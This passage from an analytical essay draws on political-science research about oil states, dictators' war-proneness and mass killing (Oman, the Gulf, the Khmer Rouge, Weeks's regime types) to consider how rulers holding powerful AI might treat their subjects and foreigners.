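Their explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that they lack the data to prove that nationalisation caused the change. Their estimate also depends heavily on when they assume the change began. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue instead that scholars have mistaken the results of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide effect of oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries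 on democracy*, compared 12 countries with weighted combinations of similar countries that had no oil shock. In most cases oil reduced democracy in the long run, but not in countries that were already very democratic.

Large oil revenues have probably helped some autocracies survive since about 1980. But a long-lived autocracy can build hospitals or neglect them, so the evidence on democracy is a poor guide to how well its people live.

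### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Between 1971 and 2010, the number of children who died young fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares the two countries because each had a single autocrat for most of that time and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. The comparison makes Oman look somewhat better than it should, since Equatorial Guinea became a major oil producer only in the 1990s. Still, Oman's government moved very quickly once it decided to spend.

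Oman's earlier ruler, Sultan Said, had oil money too. In 1968 he assigned 75 per cent of his budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He thought schools produced rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". By then a Marxist insurgency in the south aimed to overthrow monarchies across the region, and a second movement was organising in the north. In July 1970 his son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. According to British records, Qaboos saw development as a way to prevent revolution, and he also kept increasing the military budget.

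Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil money share it when they fear a mass movement that wants to take over the central government. Welfare can draw support away from such a movement, and oil money lets a ruler pay for schools and soldiers at the same time. Welfare does much less against separatists, who want their own state, or against a palace coup, which a ruler can prevent more cheaply by paying off a few insiders.

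To test this beyond Oman, the paper compared each oil-rich state that faced a revolutionary movement with a weighted combination of states that did not, whose combined trend in schooling or health had previously been similar. Over the next 15 years, secondary school enrolment rose by 15 percentage points more in the threatened states, and access to health care and education became more equal. Separatist movements had no consistent benefit, and neither did revolutionary movements in countries without oil. Repression increased in all of these groups.

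The findings have limits that matter for any comparison with AI. They hold for left-wing movements but not for the smaller group of religious and fascist ones, perhaps because only the left demanded redistribution. They also disappear when Eibl and Hertog replace oil income with income from minerals or foreign aid, although those sums were much smaller. Finally, some unmeasured feature of these countries may have caused both the revolts and the later spending.

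### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have shared their wealth widely with citizens, through free health care and schooling, subsidised housing and well-paid government jobs. They could afford this because they have few citizens, who make up roughly a tenth of residents in Qatar and the Emirates and about a third in Kuwait. Eibl and Hertog present evidence that rulers elsewhere in Arabia also expanded welfare in response to left-wing and nationalist movements after the Second World War.

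Most other residents are migrant workers, who build the towers, drive the taxis and clean the houses. They come because they earn far more than they could at home, but they receive few of the citizens' benefits and have almost no route to citizenship. Under the kafala sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay has traditionally depended on one employer. Governments have reformed parts of this system, but they can still deport a worker who organises a strike.

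The Gulf states fit poorly with the idea that rulers look after the people whose labour they need. Their economies would stop without migrants and could manage without much of the work that citizens do, yet citizens receive far more. Employers can replace any individual migrant from the many applicants abroad. Rulers can't easily replace or deport citizens, and have had reason to fear them. People seem to gain bargaining power when their labour is scarce or their anger is dangerous, not merely when their labour is useful.

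Generosity can also outlast the threat that prompted it. Oman's left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government continued to provide generous services. Withdrawing benefits may provoke opposition. In *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021), Qataris chose between competing subsidies and kinds of public spending, and their answers produced a clear ranking of what they most wanted to keep. It is hard to tell whether Gulf rulers remain generous out of habit, out of concern for their citizens or because cuts would still be risky.

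### From oil to AI

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace human workers would give governments and companies the incentives of a rentier state. They compare such AI to oil because it needs enormous investment, a few organisations will probably control it, and they can earn money from it without relying on ordinary people. They say powerful organisations care about people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who holds power. A state has a financial reason to build a school if the pupils will later pay taxes, but it loses that reason if machines will do their jobs instead.

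Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than that of oil. Oil wells run out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. Oil also leaves people to do most of the work in the rest of the economy, the army and the civil service. They discuss Oman, but doubt that concessions made from fear of revolt would protect people for long, because a government could withdraw them later, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the problem, and point to Norway, which was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil.

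A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong fairly objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the series also discusses, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The same reader found it implausible that AI could do every job and still not be dangerous in itself.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from a similar observation about taxes in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but are less confident that any human would stay in charge. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to run. The protection that comes from needing human work is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Even regimes that committed atrocities depended on people to keep running. That dependence gave people some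 influence and eventually brought down regimes that could not meet basic needs.

As AI gets better at each job, competition pushes firms and governments to hand over more decisions to it, because those that refuse fall behind. Even if each step looks sensible, people could end up unable to influence what the economy produces, or even to afford land and energy that machines use more profitably. This could happen without a coup or an AI that plots against its makers.

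The argument applies less directly to a state with AI dominance, because no foreign rival could punish it for keeping humans in charge or spending money on its population. Its ruler might still delegate so much that he lost track of what his government was doing, but competition between states would no longer force him to delegate. If his AI is intent-aligned and he keeps control of it, what he wants matters more than it does in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe.

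### What oil states still need

An oil state depends on foreigners in ways that a fully automated state would not. Oil is useful to a ruler mainly because foreigners buy it. If they stopped, Kuwait would lose most of the income it uses to import food. A state whose machines could mine, farm and manufacture would need to export only enough to pay for what it could not make itself.

Oil states have also needed foreign protectors. British officials complained for years about Sultan Said's neglect of his people and then helped to remove him, and Iran later sent troops to help Qaboos defeat the rebels. Foreign backing gives the patron a say in how the country is ruled, although a ruler with a strong patron may also feel free to repress the population. A ruler who could defeat every other state would not need a patron, so no foreign government would have that say.

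The most important difference is the ruler's dependence on soldiers. Troops ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse, which is one reason paying for clinics can be safer than fighting a mass movement. If machines replaced soldiers and police, that risk would largely disappear.

These dependencies would end at different times. A state could automate its offices years before its mines or its army, and would meanwhile need electricity, skilled technicians and imported chips. Some of the people it still needed would have more bargaining power than before, although most of the population might already have lost theirs.

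Full automation would also make generosity much cheaper. A simple inequality sets out the choice of a ruler who is deciding whether to spend a dollar on his subjects:

R + S + C > 1

Measured in dollars, R is the revenue that the spending eventually brings back, S is the value to the ruler of any change in his own security, and C is what he would pay to see his subjects better off for their own sake. S was negative for Sultan Said, because he expected educated subjects to rebel, but large and positive for Qaboos.

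R would fall to about zero if machines did all the work, and so would S if they did all the policing. Drago and Laine emphasise the loss of these reasons to spend. But a ruler who no longer feared his subjects would also lose Sultan Said's reason to keep them ignorant. And C would probably rise as he grew richer, because each dollar he gave up would matter less to him. If output grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the country produces today. Even a ruler with only mild goodwill might then pay for a comfortable life for everyone, unless he had ambitions, such as settling other planets, that could absorb any amount of wealth.

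### Predictions for different autocracies

Developmental autocracies have the most to lose from this change. In Singapore, R was high because schools and public housing helped produce skilled workers. Full automation would leave C as the main reason to continue such spending, although the government could then afford far more of it. In China, much would also depend on whether the party or its leader alone controlled the AI. The party's roughly 100 million members could insist on sharing the gains at least that widely, but only if they could still remove a leader who refused.

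Ordinary people in a kleptocracy would see a smaller change, because they already receive little. Equatorial Guinea roughly fits the analogy. The ruler's clients might lose more, because he would no longer need to buy their loyalty. But people whom a kleptocrat neglects today can often still farm or trade, which they could not do if his machines took the land.

The Gulf monarchies already have a low R for most citizens, so the loss of S would matter more. Welfare that began as insurance against revolution would then depend on habit, family ties and a sense of religious duty. Migrants would be in a worse position than citizens, since the monarchies admit them to work and could send them home once machines did their jobs. Families in South Asia who live partly on migrants' wages would lose that income.

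The theory is less informative about theocracies, because it treats rulers as people who want power and money. A religious duty to feed the poor would raise C for everyone it covers, regardless of their work. It might do nothing for unbelievers or apostates.

The analogy may be too optimistic for revolutionary regimes, because it implies only that the ruler would neglect the population. C can be negative for people whom an exclusionary ideology marks as enemies, which means the ruler would give up resources to make them worse off. Even the Khmer Rouge needed survivors to grow rice, but a ruler who did not need the population's labour would not have that reason to keep people alive.

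## Which kinds of dictatorship start wars?

A state with AI dominance would decide what happened to foreigners as well as to its own subjects, and most people on Earth would be foreigners. Autocracies have differed greatly in how readily they attack other countries. Much of the research attributes these differences to whether anyone around the leader can punish him for failure, which also seemed to affect growth.

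### Counting disputes

Wars between states are too rare to support much statistical work, so researchers usually count militarised interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The category includes Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, but it can also include a brief exchange of fire between border guards that neither government ordered.

Researchers have two main ways of recording who started a dispute. Some look for the state that made the first military move, and others for the state that wanted to change the existing situation by force. These can be different states, because a state that expects an attack may strike first. It can also be unclear when a dispute began. The Khmer Rouge raided Vietnamese villages before Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, so who started that war depends on whether the raids and invasion count as one dispute.

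Many studies count each pair of countries twice for every year, once in each direction. Whether Iraq started a dispute with Kuwait in 1990 is one observation, and whether Kuwait started one with Iraq is another. This lets researchers account for features of the pair, such as a shared border or an imbalance of power, before they compare types of regime.

### What a leader risks by losing

Weeks (2012) argued in *Strongmen and Straw Men* that regime insiders can hold some dictators to account for their foreign policy, and that these dictators are more careful about using force. Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 and stayed in power even though eight years of fighting gained Iraq almost nothing. He invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost, and ruled until an American-led army removed him in 2003. In Argentina, General Leopoldo Galtieri seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, lost them to Britain in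 June, and was out of office within days.

Her later book, *Dictators at War and Peace*, breaks the decision to fight into four judgments, about the gain from winning, the cost of fighting, the cost of defeat and the chance of victory. A simple inequality combines them. A leader will start a fight if

p × W − (1 − p) × D − C > 0

Here p is the ruler's own estimate of his chance of winning, W is what he would gain if he won, D is what he would lose if he were defeated, and C is what he would lose by fighting, whatever the result. Suppose p is 0.6, W is 10 and C is 2. If he would lose his job after a defeat, D might be 15. His expected gain from war is then −2, so he stays at peace. If he would keep his job, D might be 3. His expected gain is then 2.8, so he attacks. An unchecked ruler may also overestimate p, because his subordinates are afraid to tell him his army is weak.

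Weeks also distinguishes between civilian and military insiders. Officers learn to see force as a normal tool of policy and to distrust diplomacy, and their services can gain money and weapons from a conflict. Her two distinctions give four types of regime.

| Type | Can insiders punish the leader? | Civilian or military? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Yes | Civilian | Soviet Union under Khrushchev, North Vietnam |
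| Junta | Yes | Military | Argentina in the early 1980s |
| Boss | No | Civilian | Iraq under Saddam Hussein, Soviet Union under Stalin |
| Strongman | No | Military | Libya under Muammar Gaddafi, Uganda under Idi Amin |

Weeks tested the argument on disputes between 1945 and 2000. Bosses, strongmen and juntas all started disputes significantly more often than democracies did, but machines did not.

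Her book also examined how wars ended, and Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) summarise the results in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, a set of reviews with a reply from Weeks. Machines won their wars about as often as democracies, while bosses and strongmen lost more often and were much more likely to stay in office after losing. Their survival supports the theory's assumption that unchecked rulers have less to fear from defeat.

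### Insiders who want a war

Hein Goemans, one of the reviewers, objected that insiders can also push a leader into war. If a leader expects his colleagues to overthrow him soon, defeat would leave him little worse off, and victory might save him. Goemans thinks Galtieri was in this position. The head of the navy, Jorge Anaya, had supported Galtieri's rise to power on condition that he act on the Falklands. Galtieri also had reason to worry about what would follow a coup. Of the 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982, about 38 per cent lost it irregularly, and three-quarters of that group suffered severe punishment, most often exile.

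Weeks replied that members of the junta had wanted to take the islands even before they came to power. She found no evidence that Galtieri thought the invasion was hopeless. She also found that deposed leaders of similar juntas had rarely been punished severely. On either account, powerful men who could remove Galtieri wanted him to invade. Checks on a leader make peace more likely only if the people who can remove him are more cautious than he is.

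Japan is a more serious problem for the theory. In 1931, Japanese troops started a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's orders. Alexander Downes points out that the constitution already allowed the army to bring down any cabinet by withdrawing its minister, yet Weeks classifies Japan as a machine in 1931 and as a junta only by 1937. She replied that her scheme depends on whether the insiders are mainly officers, even when the leader is a civilian, and agreed that Japan is hard to classify. Civilian rulers who fear their armies may be common. In a data set that Downes cites, soldiers carried out 260 of 501 irregular removals of leaders.

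An online textbook chapter, *Checks and Balances*, tests more directly whether insiders restrain leaders. It combines Weeks's categories with estimates of how willing each leader was to use force. If insiders restrain their leader, his willingness should make little difference to how many disputes his country starts. It made little difference in democracies and juntas, as Weeks would expect, but also in strongman regimes. In machines and boss regimes, leaders who were more willing to use force started noticeably more disputes. This is a classroom exercise that controls only for the time since a country's last dispute. Strongmen also tend to score high on willingness, which leaves few cautious ones for comparison. Still, the result for machines is the opposite of what Weeks's theory predicts.

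### Dangerous neighbourhoods

Juntas might start more disputes because of how officers think, or because armies tend to take power in countries with dangerous neighbours. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, tested the second explanation. A state with a rival for its territory needs a large army, and a large army can more easily take over the government. Kim found that juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rival as in countries with no rival. Other types of autocracy showed no such pattern.

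Kim then estimated how likely each type of regime was to make the first military move against another country between 1946 and 2000. The table shows these estimates converted into odds relative to a democracy's. A value of 2.5 means the regime's odds of starting a dispute with a given country in a given year were two and a half times a democracy's.

| Type of regime | Basic controls | Adding territorial rivalry | Also adding other differences between pairs |
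|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3* |
| Machine | 1.2* | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Monarchy | 0.9* | 0.9* | 0.5 |

*Not significantly different from a democracy at the 5 per cent level.

The last column adjusts for each pair of countries' usual level of hostility, since some pairs quarrel much more than their borders and armies would suggest. With basic controls, juntas start significantly more disputes than machines. The difference is no longer significant once Kim accounts for territorial rivalry, and in the last column machines start slightly more. In a separate test without controls for rivalry, juntas started more disputes than machines over territory but not over other issues. If juntas were more violent in general, they should have started more disputes of both kinds.

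Kim's correction may go too far. One of the two measures of rivalry identifies pairs of states with at least three disputes over the same issues, so controlling for it removes some of the behaviour Kim is trying to explain. The other avoids this problem by relying on evidence of how leaders saw each other. But as Kim acknowledges, a military government might also start a rivalry to strengthen its position at home.

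The estimates also cast doubt on two of Weeks's other findings. Machines start significantly more disputes than democracies in the second and third columns. In the third, strongmen start hardly more disputes than machines, even though nobody can check strongmen. Kim's definition may explain part of the disagreement, because it counts some party regimes with a dominant leader as machines. When Kim counts each country's disputes in a year instead of looking at pairs of countries, machines again look much like democracies.

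Kim's most consistent result is that civilian personalist rulers start the most disputes. This holds for every measure of conflict in the study, including one that counts only disputes in which a state used force. Monarchies start the fewest, although one earlier theory predicted that monarchs would fight more because they often face prison or death after losing power.

These differences are small compared with the effect of geography. In the model with basic controls, sharing a border multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 42. A belligerent ruler usually needs a neighbour and something to fight about before he can start a war.

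### Revolution and oil

Revolutionary leaders have already risked their lives by using force and won. *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (Colgan and Weeks, 2015) argues that revolutions bring such people to power and often result in personalist dictatorships that leave them unchecked. It finds that revolutions that led to personalist rule were significantly more likely to cause international conflict than those that led to other forms of government.

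Oil can also free a revolutionary leader from restraint. *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) studied 170 countries from 1945 to 2001. In this study, a government is revolutionary if its leader took power through armed force or a mass uprising and then made radical changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property, religion and the status of women. Only 84 of 1,076 governments met this standard. A petrostate is a country whose net oil exports are worth at least 10 per cent of GDP.

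Petrostates were the aggressor in disputes 94 per cent more often than other states, and the target 30 per cent more often. The common idea that countries attack petrostates for their oil therefore explains less of the pattern than petrostates' own aggression does. Revolutionary petrostates were more than three times as likely as other states to launch a dispute. Oil had little or no effect on aggression in states without a revolutionary government.

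Colgan explains this by two opposing effects. Oil money buys weapons and political support, so a leader can survive a failed war. But oil exporters have a lot to lose if war interrupts their trade or foreign governments freeze their assets. For a cautious ruler the second effect may cancel the first, while an aggressive one will use the freedom oil gives him. Kuwait was far less aggressive than Libya, though it had at least as much oil and military equipment and a population of roughly similar size.

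The finding rests on only 125 country-years of revolutionary rule in petrostates, so a few long-lived regimes such as Gaddafi's probably influence it heavily. If it is right, AI income could act like oil income, making aggressive rulers more dangerous without making cautious ones aggressive. A largely automated economy would also have less foreign trade for a war to interrupt, which would weaken the main reason Colgan gives for oil states to avoid war.

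### Russia and China

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a useful test of Weeks's theory because she had published it a decade earlier. In January 2016, after Russia had annexed Crimea, Dan Reiter wrote in the roundtable that the Russian elite could substantially reduce the country's aggression if it found a way to constrain the president. The elite had not found one by the time of the invasion. Three days beforehand, Vladimir Putin questioned senior officials one by one on television and scolded the head of foreign intelligence for giving an unclear answer. His army then failed to take Kyiv, which it had expected to capture quickly. Putin stayed in office despite enormous losses and an armed mutiny in 2023.

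All of this fits a boss who hears little bad news and can survive a failed campaign, but it does not show that a more constrained Russian leader would have kept the peace. Putin had publicly argued that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and some members of the elite agreed with him. A collective leadership with the same view might have invaded too, although perhaps with a better plan.

Conflict can also help create personalist rule. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of a civil conflict is a temporary shock that lets a dictator concentrate power in his own hands. Putin rose to the presidency during a war in Chechnya. If wars between states have a similar effect, personalist rule and war are linked partly because war helps create personalist rule.

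China matters more for AI and is harder to classify. Weeks generally treats China after 1976 as a machine. Reiter inferred from this that China was generally unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea, and that China and the United States were unlikely to fight each other.

Even if Weeks is right about machines on average, her finding may not apply to China. China invaded Vietnam in 1979, when by her classification it was already a machine. It has not invaded another country since, but an average for many regimes is weak reassurance about one large state with several territorial claims. Communist states account for 387 of the 627 country-years of machine rule in her data, but Alex Weisiger, another reviewer, found in a preliminary analysis that the peaceful record of machines came mainly from non-communist ones, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party and Malaysia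 under Mahathir Mohamad. If that holds up, Weeks's finding is less relevant to China than it appears.

China may also no longer be a machine. Xi Jinping had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018 and began a third term as party leader in 2022 with a top committee made up of his allies. Kim's estimates imply that moving fully from machine to boss would roughly double China's odds of starting a dispute with any given country. This assumes that the type of regime causes the difference. Most disputes also fall far short of war, and the prospect of fighting a nuclear-armed opponent should restrain even a leader whom nobody at home can punish.

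Iran is harder still to place. Weeks's four types cover 2,053 country-years, but another 1,446 belong to stable autocracies outside her scheme, including Iran and most monarchies. Weisiger argues that Iran could plausibly count as a machine because its clerics can hold leaders to account. Reiter notes that anyone who accepts this might see a nuclear-armed Iran as a smaller threat. But Colgan classifies the government that followed Iran's 1979 revolution as revolutionary, which would predict a greater threat in a state with so much oil. A forecast for Iran therefore depends heavily on which features a researcher emphasises.

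### Disputes and world domination

None of these studies measures how much of the world a government wants to control. Gaddafi repeatedly sent troops into Chad and supported at least thirty insurgencies abroad, but he had no prospect of ruling more than his own region. The Soviet Union after Stalin, which Weeks classifies as a machine, was officially committed to the worldwide victory of communism, yet it avoided open war with the United States. Weisiger suggests that communist leaders may have been cautious because they believed communism would eventually win and saw no need to take risks. Statistics on disputes cannot distinguish such patience from modest aims.

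AI dominance would make this distinction much more important. Its holder could expect to win almost any conflict with few losses, so p would be close to 1 and C close to zero. D would hardly matter, because defeat would be very unlikely. Insiders who restrain a leader because they fear losing a war would have little reason to do so, even if they could still remove him. He might not need to start a dispute, since other governments could give way before he made a threat.

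The decision would then depend mostly on W, how much the rulers want from the rest of the world. W might be small for a kleptocrat who already has more money than he can spend. It would be large for a government that considers its neighbours' land its own, or believes that everyone should live under its ideology, even if it had started few wars before.

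## Which kinds of dictatorship kill on a mass scale?

Few governments have wanted to change their societies as much as the Khmer Rouge did, and probably none in the twentieth century killed a larger share of its own population. Its leaders wanted to rid Cambodia of classes, markets, religion and foreign influence within a few years. They planned to triple rice yields through collective farming and use rice exports to pay for industry.

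In April 1975 Khmer Rouge soldiers captured Cambodia's capital, Phnom Penh, and marched about two million people out of it within days, including hospital patients. The party called them "new people" and gave them less food than the "base people", who had lived in Khmer Rouge villages during the civil war. Harvests fell far short of the targets, but local officials were afraid to admit it and sent the government rice that villagers needed to eat. Hunger, exhaustion and untreated disease killed hundreds of thousands, and executions killed hundreds of thousands more. At S-21, a secret prison in a former school, interrogators tortured at least 14,000 people into confessing that they worked for foreign intelligence services. Many of the prisoners were party members, and almost none survived.

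The Khmer Rouge killed some people for their class or politics and others for their ethnicity. Harff (2003) points out in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* that the Cham, a targeted Muslim minority, posed no obvious threat to the leadership. The historian Ben Kiernan estimates that about 15 per cent of rural Khmers among the "base people" died, compared with 25 per cent of Khmers from the cities, 36 per cent of the Cham and half of the ethnic Chinese. Almost none of the Vietnamese who had stayed in the country survived.

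Nobody counted Cambodia's dead at the time, so demographers estimate how many people would have been alive in 1979 if death rates had stayed normal. This is difficult because the last census before the killing dated from 1962. Most recent results lie between 1.5 and 2.25 million deaths, or roughly 20 to 30 per cent of a population of nearly eight million. Harff gives a range of 1.9 to 3.5 million but warns that some of the tolls she lists are "little more than guesses". Her upper figure would be more than 40 per cent of the population, well above what demographers find.

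The Khmer Rouge's raids on Vietnamese villages from 1977 provoked Vietnam, a much stronger neighbour, to invade in late December 1978. Its army took Phnom Penh within two weeks. Leaders who blame every failure on hidden enemies always have a reason to keep killing, and Pol Pot's deputy, Nuon Chea, still explained the regime's failure this way many years later: "we failed because the enemy's spies attacked and sabotaged us from the start" (quoted in Kim 2016, *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*).

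### Which upheavals lead to mass murder?

Cambodia had a civil war, a revolution, an unchecked leader and an ideology that marked out enemies, so we cannot tell from that case alone which of these mattered most. Harff compared 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997 to find out why 35 of them led to genocide or "politicide" and the rest did not. In a genocide, the killers choose their victims mainly by ethnic or religious identity, and in a politicide mainly by political opposition. Her definition requires a sustained effort to destroy a group, in whole or in part, but sets no minimum number of deaths, so it includes the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran after its revolution.

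She found six features that helped distinguish the 35 cases. Hazlett's *New Lessons Learned?* later identified a flaw in how she had selected her data. The last column of the table shows which features still predicted mass killing after he corrected it.

| Feature of the country | Multiplies the odds by | Still predicts after Hazlett's correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.4 | Yes |
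| Earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.4 | No |
| Little foreign trade relative to GDP | 2.6 | Yes |
| Leaders mainly from an ethnic minority | 2.6 | No |
| Exclusionary ideology among the leaders | 2.55 | Yes |
| Severe upheaval over the previous 15 years | 1.7 | Borderline |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. In Harff's model, a country in turmoil with none of the six features has a 2.8 per cent chance of genocide or politicide, so its odds are about 0.029. If the country is an autocracy whose leaders hold an exclusionary ideology, the odds become

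0.029 × 3.4 × 2.55 = 0.25

which is a probability of 20 per cent. With all six features, the probability is 90 per cent. Ethnic diversity made no difference, and neither did poverty, which makes civil wars more likely but did not help to predict which of them would end in mass murder.

Hazlett shows that nobody could have used these probabilities as forecasts. For the cases that ended in genocide or politicide, Harff used data from the year before the killing began, which a forecaster could identify only afterwards. For the other cases, she used one year from around the start of the turmoil. Her analysis therefore did not test whether the model could tell a year that led to genocide from a quieter year in the same war. Mass killing followed 28 per cent of her observations but fewer than 3.5 per cent of all years of turmoil. Anyone who read her results as the risk for the coming year would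 expect about eight times too many genocides.

Hazlett corrected this by using data from the year before the turmoil began in every case, so the model estimates the odds of mass killing at any point in the crisis. It fits about as well as the original, and the two features that matter most for comparing autocracies become stronger predictors. Autocracy now multiplies the odds by about 4.6 and exclusionary ideology by about 3.7.

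### South Korea and the Khmer Rouge in one category

Harff's list of exclusionary ideologies includes many that never led to genocide, and it puts some of the most successful developmental autocracies in the same category as Democratic Kampuchea. She codes strict Marxist-Leninist states as exclusionary, including China and Vietnam until 1998, long after both had begun market reforms. Taiwan and South Korea are on the list until the 1980s because their military-dominated governments were rigidly anti-communist. Saudi Arabia is on it because it is governed by religious law. The list also includes Turkey and Egypt, which kept Islamic movements out of politics.

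This breadth keeps the link between ideology and killing from being true by definition, as it would be if she had applied the label only to regimes that went on to kill. East Germany, for example, counts as exclusionary throughout its history but never committed mass murder. But an average over such different regimes probably understates the danger from the most extreme and overstates it for the mildest, so it is little help in judging how Vietnam in 1998 differed from Cambodia in 1975.

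A record of economic development doesn't rule out mass murder either. Suharto, who later presided over three decades of rising incomes in Indonesia, came to power during massacres that his army organised in 1965 and 1966. Harff estimates that between 500,000 and a million people died, most of them accused of communism. She lists another 100,000 to 200,000 deaths in East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975, so much of that killing took place while Indonesia's economy was growing quickly.

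She wrote in 2003 that China's leaders had become more pragmatic than their predecessors and that trade would probably restrain them, but that the repression of Tibetans and Uyghurs might still escalate. It did escalate from 2017, when the government began detaining perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Birth rates there fell sharply as officials enforced birth limits and sterilisation. The United States government and several parliaments have called this genocide, which under the United Nations convention can include measures intended to prevent births. There is little evidence of mass killing. A state with enough police, cameras and camps can break up a group without killing most of its members, and a death count will miss much of that harm.

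### Revolutionaries who stay in power

Revolutions often leave the kind of turmoil in which mass killing happens, but they also bring unusual leaders to power. Kim tried to separate these effects with data on 162 countries from 1955 to 2004, using Colgan's definition of a revolutionary government. Revolutionary leaders ruled in 13 per cent of the country-years but began 18 of the 41 genocides and politicides. After controlling for war, income and political instability, Kim estimates that a revolutionary leader had a 1.3 per cent chance of starting one in any given year, compared with 0.3 per cent for other leaders. Over twenty years at constant risk, the chances would be about 23 and 6 per cent. Leaders who seized power without trying to remake society, mostly in coups, were not significantly more likely to start a genocide or politicide than leaders who took office by regular means.

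The risk of mass killing was high in the first five years after a revolution, but it was also high between ten and twenty-five years after. Turmoil alone does not seem to explain this pattern, because its effect should fade as the new government becomes secure. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, seventeen years after he came to power. Kim suggests that ageing revolutionaries may return to radical measures when society has not become what they fought for.

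Only revolutionary leaders with an exclusionary ideology, about half of the total, were clearly more likely than ordinary leaders to start a mass killing; the rest did not differ significantly from ordinary leaders. Revolutionary leaders as a group were still more likely to start one when Kim controlled for dependence on oil and for Geddes and colleagues' regime types. Their higher rate is therefore not explained by whether a party, an army or a strongman holds power, although that seems to matter for growth and war.

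The study cannot separate the effect of ideology from everything else revolutionaries have in common, such as their appetite for risk and the loyal party and army that many of them built during the fighting. It also counts only the founding generation as revolutionary leaders, which includes Stalin but not Khrushchev. The results are therefore weak evidence about today's China, where the founders are long dead.

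### Counting the dead since 1800

Harff and Kim both count episodes, which gives a politicide with 5,000 victims the same weight as the Cambodian genocide. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* instead adds up the deaths from all episodes of mass violence since 1800 that killed more than 500,000 people. It attributes 60 per cent of these deaths, or 153 million, to totalitarian regimes and 30 per cent, or 76 million, to other authoritarian regimes. Democracies account for less than 3 per cent, and non-state groups for the rest. The paper also classifies the deaths by motive and attributes 69 per cent to ideological fanatics.

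These shares of deaths do not measure risk, because they do not account for how many people lived under each kind of regime or for how long. A few enormous events also dominate the total. The classification depends on the essay's readings of history, many of which it describes as uncertain.

The essay's most consequential judgement is which famines to count. It tries to count only deliberate killing, as evidence of what rulers valued for its own sake. It includes the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33, on the grounds that Stalin deliberately made it worse. It leaves out about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward, which it blames on deluded theories of farming, and another 25 to 30 million in the famines of British India. Adding both would leave the totalitarian share of deaths almost unchanged, at about 59 per cent. The democratic share would rise to about a tenth if Britain's parliamentary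 government were held responsible for the Indian famines, although Indians could not vote their rulers out.

Mao's case is hard to classify as either blunder or murder. Officials went on seizing grain while peasants starved. Mao may not have wanted anyone to starve, but in 1959 he purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the policy, which made it dangerous to tell him that people were starving.

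Deaths are also an incomplete measure of harm. By the essay's estimate, North Korea's government has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, which would not place it near the top of any ranking of regimes by death toll. Yet most of the country's 26 million people live in poverty and fear, under constant threat of prison camps.

### Leopold's Congo

A ruler can cause death on this scale without wanting to remake anyone. From 1885 to 1908, King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his private possession. When world demand for rubber rose in the 1890s, his agents forced villagers to collect it from wild vines. Soldiers held women hostage until their husbands met a quota, burned villages that refused, and cut off people's hands. Estimates of the population loss run from about one million to more than ten million. They vary widely because nobody had taken a census,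 and because hunger, disease and a fall in births caused most of the loss.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* ranks Leopold's Congo among the ten worst atrocities since 1800 and attributes it mainly to greed, with colonial racism contributing. Other kleptocrats have been far less deadly. Mobutu later ruled much the same territory, and Harff lists one politicide under him, with 3,000 to 4,000 victims. The two rulers' sources of income may explain part of the difference. Mobutu could live on mines, loans and aid, while Leopold's income depended on forcing millions of people to work.

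The Congo is therefore an exception to the idea that people are safer when their ruler needs their labour. Leopold needed it badly, but he could take it by force and lost little when a worker died. If machines had gathered the rubber, he would have lost his main reason to terrorise the villagers.

### Killing to defeat a rival

Mass killing is dangerous for the person who orders it, because it gives the victims strong reason to fight and may bring in foreign armies. Purging powerful colleagues is also dangerous, since they may strike first with a coup. Yet Mao, Pol Pot and the organisers of the Rwandan genocide did both at the same time. *Genocidal Consolidation* (van der Maat 2020) argues that they did so because the mass killing helped them win a struggle inside the regime.

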